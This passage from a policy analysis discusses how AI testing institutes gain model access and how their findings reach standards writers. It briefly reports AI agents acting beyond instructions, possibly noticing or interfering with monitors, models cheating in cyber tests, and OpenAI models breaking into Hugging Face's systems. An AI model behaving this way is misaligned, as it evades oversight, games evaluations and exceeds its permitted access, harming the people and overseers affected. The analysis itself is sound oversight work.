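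The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but they would have to start again.

### Duty or goodwill

The best argument for a legal duty to provide access is that it doesn't depend on a company's willingness to cooperate. The EU would need a new law to repeal Article 92. That law could still change, since the EU has already softened other parts of the AI Act and the US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute.

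A company could do the minimum to comply with a legal request, providing a working connection and many documents but no useful conversation. The July regulation bans technical limits that would seriously hinder a test, but no regulation can make engineers volunteer what they know, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did when they worked with AISI on safeguards in 2025. The AI Office therefore has good reason to try talking first, but not to give up the legal right, which matters when a company stops talking.

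Litigation could take longer than a model stays current. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, against X in December 2023, and took two years to impose a fine. At AISI's February rate, AI's hacking ability would double about five times in two years. The Commission can demand a model long before it reaches a decision on fines, but a developer determined to refuse might be willing to pay a late fine and hand over an old model.

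Companies have delayed releases in Europe before. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months after most of the world, and in 2024 Meta held back models that could handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Those disputes were mainly about personal data, and a few weeks of testing would be a much smaller burden than retraining a model. Still, a delayed release would hurt the testers too, who would lose ordinary customer access and, quite possibly, their legal claim to the model.

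The history of drug regulation suggests that staffing matters as much as the legal right. By the late 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration had had the power to keep untested drugs off the market for decades, yet a typical review took more than two years, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees and hire more people, and review times roughly halved by the end of the decade. Similar fees could pay for AI testers, but the testers' budget would then depend on the companies whose models they judge.

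## Whether testers' knowledge reaches the people who write standards

Access, compute and staff benefit the institute that has them. Most standards experts work elsewhere, so they learn what testers have learned only if someone passes it on. Several documents usually come between a test and an adopted standard, and most of the detail is lost.

### From a test to an adopted text

Testers know the most about an unreleased model. After a few weeks with it, they know which prompts failed, how close a failed attack came to working and which results they don't quite trust. Like Collins's laser builders, they can't write all of this down, and much of it never leaves the team.

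Testers send their internal reports to the developer and to the officials who need them, and confidentiality keeps the reports from almost everyone else. When AISI reported on OpenAI's weak safeguards in 2025, for example, the public saw only a short account of the work. Classification restricts access further. Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see results from the classified hacking benchmark, as Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in a letter to the White House.

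Some of the knowledge reaches published guidance. The clearest American example is AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices reflect CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models with leading American organizations, along with other research. The center had published its first pre-deployment results 14 months before the draft.

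Guidance tends to become vaguer when testers have no settled method to pass on. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute drafted AI 800-1, a document on the misuse of powerful models. The software trade association SIIA asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" wherever it could not yet offer technical guidance.

Publication can also be slow for a document with no secrets in it. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025) proposed a way to find out whether AI standards achieve their goals. By November 2024, NIST had approved the paper for release as a public draft, but what appears to be the same work came out as a NIST contractor report in 2026.

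Guidance becomes a standard only if someone proposes it to a committee and the members agree. They can rewrite any of it, and they may want evidence the testers aren't allowed to share. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) normally allows about three years for the process, so any model that led to a clause will probably be obsolete by the time the clause takes effect.

Testers' knowledge sometimes spreads more directly. CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI products before agencies buy them. An international network of AI institutes has published its own list of good measurement practices and open questions, according to NIST. Developers also report some of the testers' findings. Transformer noted in July that the safety reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos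 and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI.

### Three drafting bodies

NIST staff write the agency's guidance, publishing a draft for public comment and then revising it. CAISI's duties include developing guidelines with the rest of NIST and helping industry develop voluntary standards, so the same small center both tests unreleased models and writes advice on testing. NIST does not say which authors have tested such models, but those who haven't can ask colleagues who have.

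NIST also tries to influence formal standards before committees start drafting them. In its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025, staff collect ideas from the public, write a preliminary text and offer it to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics were documentation of models and datasets, and methods of testing AI. The pilot could save a committee months of drafting, and it gives CAISI's testers a direct way to contribute, though the committee can still change any of the text.

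The main international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission. National standards bodies nominate its experts, who come mostly from companies, universities and government agencies and whose employers usually pay for their time. Each participating country, including China, has one vote. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat.

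Europe's committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, works in much the same way, with experts from European national bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The first, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. To make up time, CEN and CENELEC then let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and allowed some standards to skip the final vote. This should speed up the work, but it gives more influence to the members of those groups.

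Neither committee gives its members access to unreleased models. Some members may have it through their jobs at a developer or a government institute, but no public list shows how many. An expert from a developer may know its next model well but be unable to discuss it. They can still object that a clause is impractical, and nobody else on the committee can check. Letting independent members check such objections is a better reason to give some of them access than the worry that the whole committee will fall behind.

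JTC 21 needs such access less than its name might suggest, because the Commission's 2023 request concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, not frontier models as such. The EU's detailed rules for frontier developers are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted outside the committee in less than a year.

### How many models fit into one standard

ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on the basic concepts and terms of AI, shows how slow a committee can be. SC 42 first met in April 2018, took up this standard as one of its earliest projects, and published it in July 2022. In that time, OpenAI released GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. ChatGPT followed four months later, and SC 42 had to start work on an amendment about generative AI.

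Most of the standard did not need replacing, because terms such as "training data" and "machine learning" mean much the same for GPT-3 as for its successors. A list of what AI could do would have gone out of date much faster. If AISI's February 2026 doubling time of 4.7 months held for another 51 months, the time horizon of AI hacking would double almost 11 times, and any capability threshold from a first draft would be obsolete.

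NIST's guidance comes out faster, but so do new models. The public had 60 days to comment on AI 800-2, and in that time Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.4. NIST's November draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), allows 90 days. Shortening comment periods would make it harder for small organizations to take part.

Formal standards can also be written quickly when someone else has done most of the drafting. Britain published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification by April. The British government had already consulted on the text, and NIST wants roughly the same advantage from its zero drafts.

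### Clauses that need a current tester

In October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance for developers whose AI agents do something they were not told to do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers training and evaluation, so many of the models involved will be unreleased. If access matters anywhere in official guidance, it should matter here. The agencies did not sort their ten practices by the knowledge each requires, but a rough division is possible:

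| Practice | Does the drafter need current hands-on knowledge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Yes | Newer agents may get around older barriers |
| Staff and organizational readiness | No | Mostly a matter of roles, contacts and training |
| Monitoring for unexpected activity | Yes | Useful warning signs depend on how agents behave |
| Checking and securing the monitors | Yes | An agent may notice a monitor or interfere with it |
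| Collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence | Partly | Record-keeping is stable, but analysis is not |
| Stopping the activity | Partly | The authority to stop an agent is stable, but the means may change |
| Checking containment before restarting | Yes | The test must match the agent's abilities |
| Coordinating with affected parties | No | Ordinary incident management |
| Notifying the government | No | Needs a contact, a deadline and a list of facts |
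| Sharing information publicly | No | Mostly a decision about disclosure |

Four of the ten practices clearly need someone who knows how recent agents behave, and two more need one for part of the work. A drafter with no access could write the other four by adapting ordinary cybersecurity guidance, as the agencies did throughout the document. One of their sources was NIST's general guide to incident response, whose previous edition was in use from 2012 to 2025, a period covering almost the whole history of modern AI.

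AI 800-2 has a similar mixture. Its sections cover choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting results. Advice on choosing benchmarks goes out of date as models become too capable for them, and advice on running tests goes out of date as testers learn more about elicitation, as AISI did with token limits. But a requirement to state how many attempts a model had and how uncertain the score is will probably still be sensible in ten years.

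Some technical guidance relies on reading and conversation. NIST (2026) says its November draft on attacks against AI agents draws on an extensive literature review, talks with experts and research by its own staff. The draft sets out a shared vocabulary for other standards to use. NIST published earlier editions in January 2024 and March 2025, so it has kept up reasonably well by revising often. This supports Collins and Evans's view that people can learn to judge a field by talking to its practitioners.

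Much guidance is written for organizations that buy AI rather than build it. GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) quotes Stevie Bergman, who leads applied systems at CAISI, as saying at a May 2026 conference that adopters needed to be able to tell which system suited them. A hospital choosing a product needs advice about the version on sale, and the person writing that advice gains little from seeing the next version.

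### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those officials, and CAISI would keep testing models internally.

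The Journal's unnamed sources linked the decision to fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The White House did not confirm this, and its spokeswoman told the paper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did, so a struggle over who should do that work may also have influenced the decision.

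Congress started asking questions earlier than the Associated Press's account suggests. In a June 26 letter, Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that published findings help other American researchers and warn companies about unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI.

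On August 13, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a longer list of requests. He asked for the specific justification for blocking the reports, for removing two directors and for taking down documents about CAISI's agreements with developers. He also asked whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, since it had reportedly stopped publishing those results. Khanna wanted answers by September 1. In November, the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, according to ABC News.

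Despite the halt, CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on July 17 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3 on July 23. The administration has not explained why. It may have allowed exceptions for foreign models, or for results that made American models look good. NIST's list of AI updates shows no further evaluations of specific models after July, although Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and Japan's institute published tests of it.

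CAISI had published no separate report on an American model since its renaming in June 2025. The halt therefore took away less than news headlines suggested, at least for standards experts, who need testing methods more than scores. NIST's GLM-5.2 report has appendices on testing methods. Guidance also continued, with three drafts or sets of practices between October and the end of November. But without recent results, outsiders are less able to see whether a recommended method works.

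AISI kept publishing throughout, releasing its work on token budgets, its findings on GPT-6 Astra and its investigation of Mythos 5 between July and October. An American standards expert looking for a government's view of the newest American models could get more from the British government than from the American one. But for part of September and October, the White House was asking developers to withhold new models from AISI while CAISI's reports remained on hold. During those weeks, neither institute could give the public an independent pre-release test of Anthropic's latest models.

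### Ways to pass the knowledge on

One remedy is to give some committee members security clearances, so that they can learn from classified tests. A cleared member could tell that a proposed test was out of date, but would have trouble explaining why to colleagues. SC 42 works by consensus among countries that include China, and an American expert can't show the committee classified evidence.

A standards committee that accepts advice it can't examine can't tell whether the advice is good, as two cases from cryptography show. In the 1970s the NSA helped change the design of the Data Encryption Standard without a public explanation, and many researchers suspected sabotage. Around 1990 researchers discovered a method of attack that the changed design resisted unusually well, so the secret advice had been good. In 2006 NIST standardized a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, which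 ISO also adopted. Researchers soon warned that it could contain a back door, and NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion.

Secondments avoid some of this. A standards expert could spend six months working on models with a testing team and return with a better sense of which methods to trust. Ten such placements a year would cost $1.75 million, using the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee. That is more than a sixth of CAISI's annual allocation, though a much smaller share of AISI's.

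Secondments would rule out many committee members, because developers would object to a competitor's employee seeing their unreleased models. The best candidates are academics, civil servants and people from nonprofits, who often struggle to find time even for committee work. The institute would probably have to pay their salaries.

Published summaries reach far more people for less money. A useful summary would include the model version, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts, the token limit and the main ways the test went wrong. It could leave out working attacks and the exact tasks. NIST has published a related list of open measurement questions that CAISI encountered in its work. Summaries fail when a developer can remove the important part, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence, so an institute needs to settle in advance what it may publish.

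Knowledge can also reach standards writers late. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop report on November 2, more than two weeks after the October guidance on much the same subject. Between the workshop and the report, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Other drafters would have found a short, rough note in June more useful than the polished report.

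The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a more ambitious remedy, aimed at the executive order. Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the test for a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside this process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for the government but are run by universities or nonprofits. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

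The centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and expense but considers the cost manageable. The time may be harder to find, because the government gets at most 30 days with each model and the centers would have to share them. The centers would also need developers to keep volunteering their models, and would depend on the Defense Department for their work.

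How much the plan helped standards writers would depend on what the assessors could publish. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several of these centers, developed its ATT&CK catalog of hackers' methods from an internal research project, for example, and made it public in 2015. Security teams around the world now use its terms. But if an assessment were classified and had no public version, only a few more people would learn the results.

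Liu also suggests that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for the trusted partners that get early access to models. This suggestion is less conspicuous than Liu's other one and would help standards experts more directly. The criteria would describe what a partner must be able to do, and anyone could read and criticize them without learning how well a particular model can hack.

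A related plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer choose and pay their own. If the plan worked, it would also increase the number of experienced testers who could join a standards committee without representing a developer.

### Leaving measurements to the institutes

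Another view is that standards experts don't need to keep up with the newest models, because standards should describe stable processes and leave measurements that change to the institutes. A standard could require a developer to test each model before release, use a method that a competent institute currently recommends, record the settings and name the person who decides what to do about the results. The institute would publish the method and revise it when necessary.

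American building codes do something similar for earthquakes. Engineers follow the code's design rules, while the US Geological Survey estimates how strongly the ground is likely to shake in each place and updates its estimates every few years, so the people who write rules for steel beams don't need to be seismologists. The international AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023, sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems but doesn't limit how capable a model may be. Companies still seek certification under it.

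Lawmakers and regulators can also set thresholds without the committee. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can change that number without a new law.

The weakness of this view is that testing processes also go out of date. A good process standard from 2024 might have required testers to report how many messages a model could send in each attempt, and that requirement would still be useful. It probably would not have required them to check whether the model had cheated, because few people then expected cheating to turn up in every cyber test AISI ran. Somebody had to notice the problem before a committee could write a rule about it. But the committee could write that rule without seeing the models itself, as long as AISI published its findings and the committee could amend the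 standard within a year or so instead of waiting for a full revision.

A standard that relies on an institute's measurements also stops working properly when the institute stops publishing. If a committee had tied its requirements to CAISI's public model evaluations, in early December 2026 it would have been relying on evaluations from July or earlier, because those were the most recent on NIST's list. Committees that want to divide the work in this way should name more than one acceptable source, preferably in different countries, and say what developers must do if one of them stops publishing.
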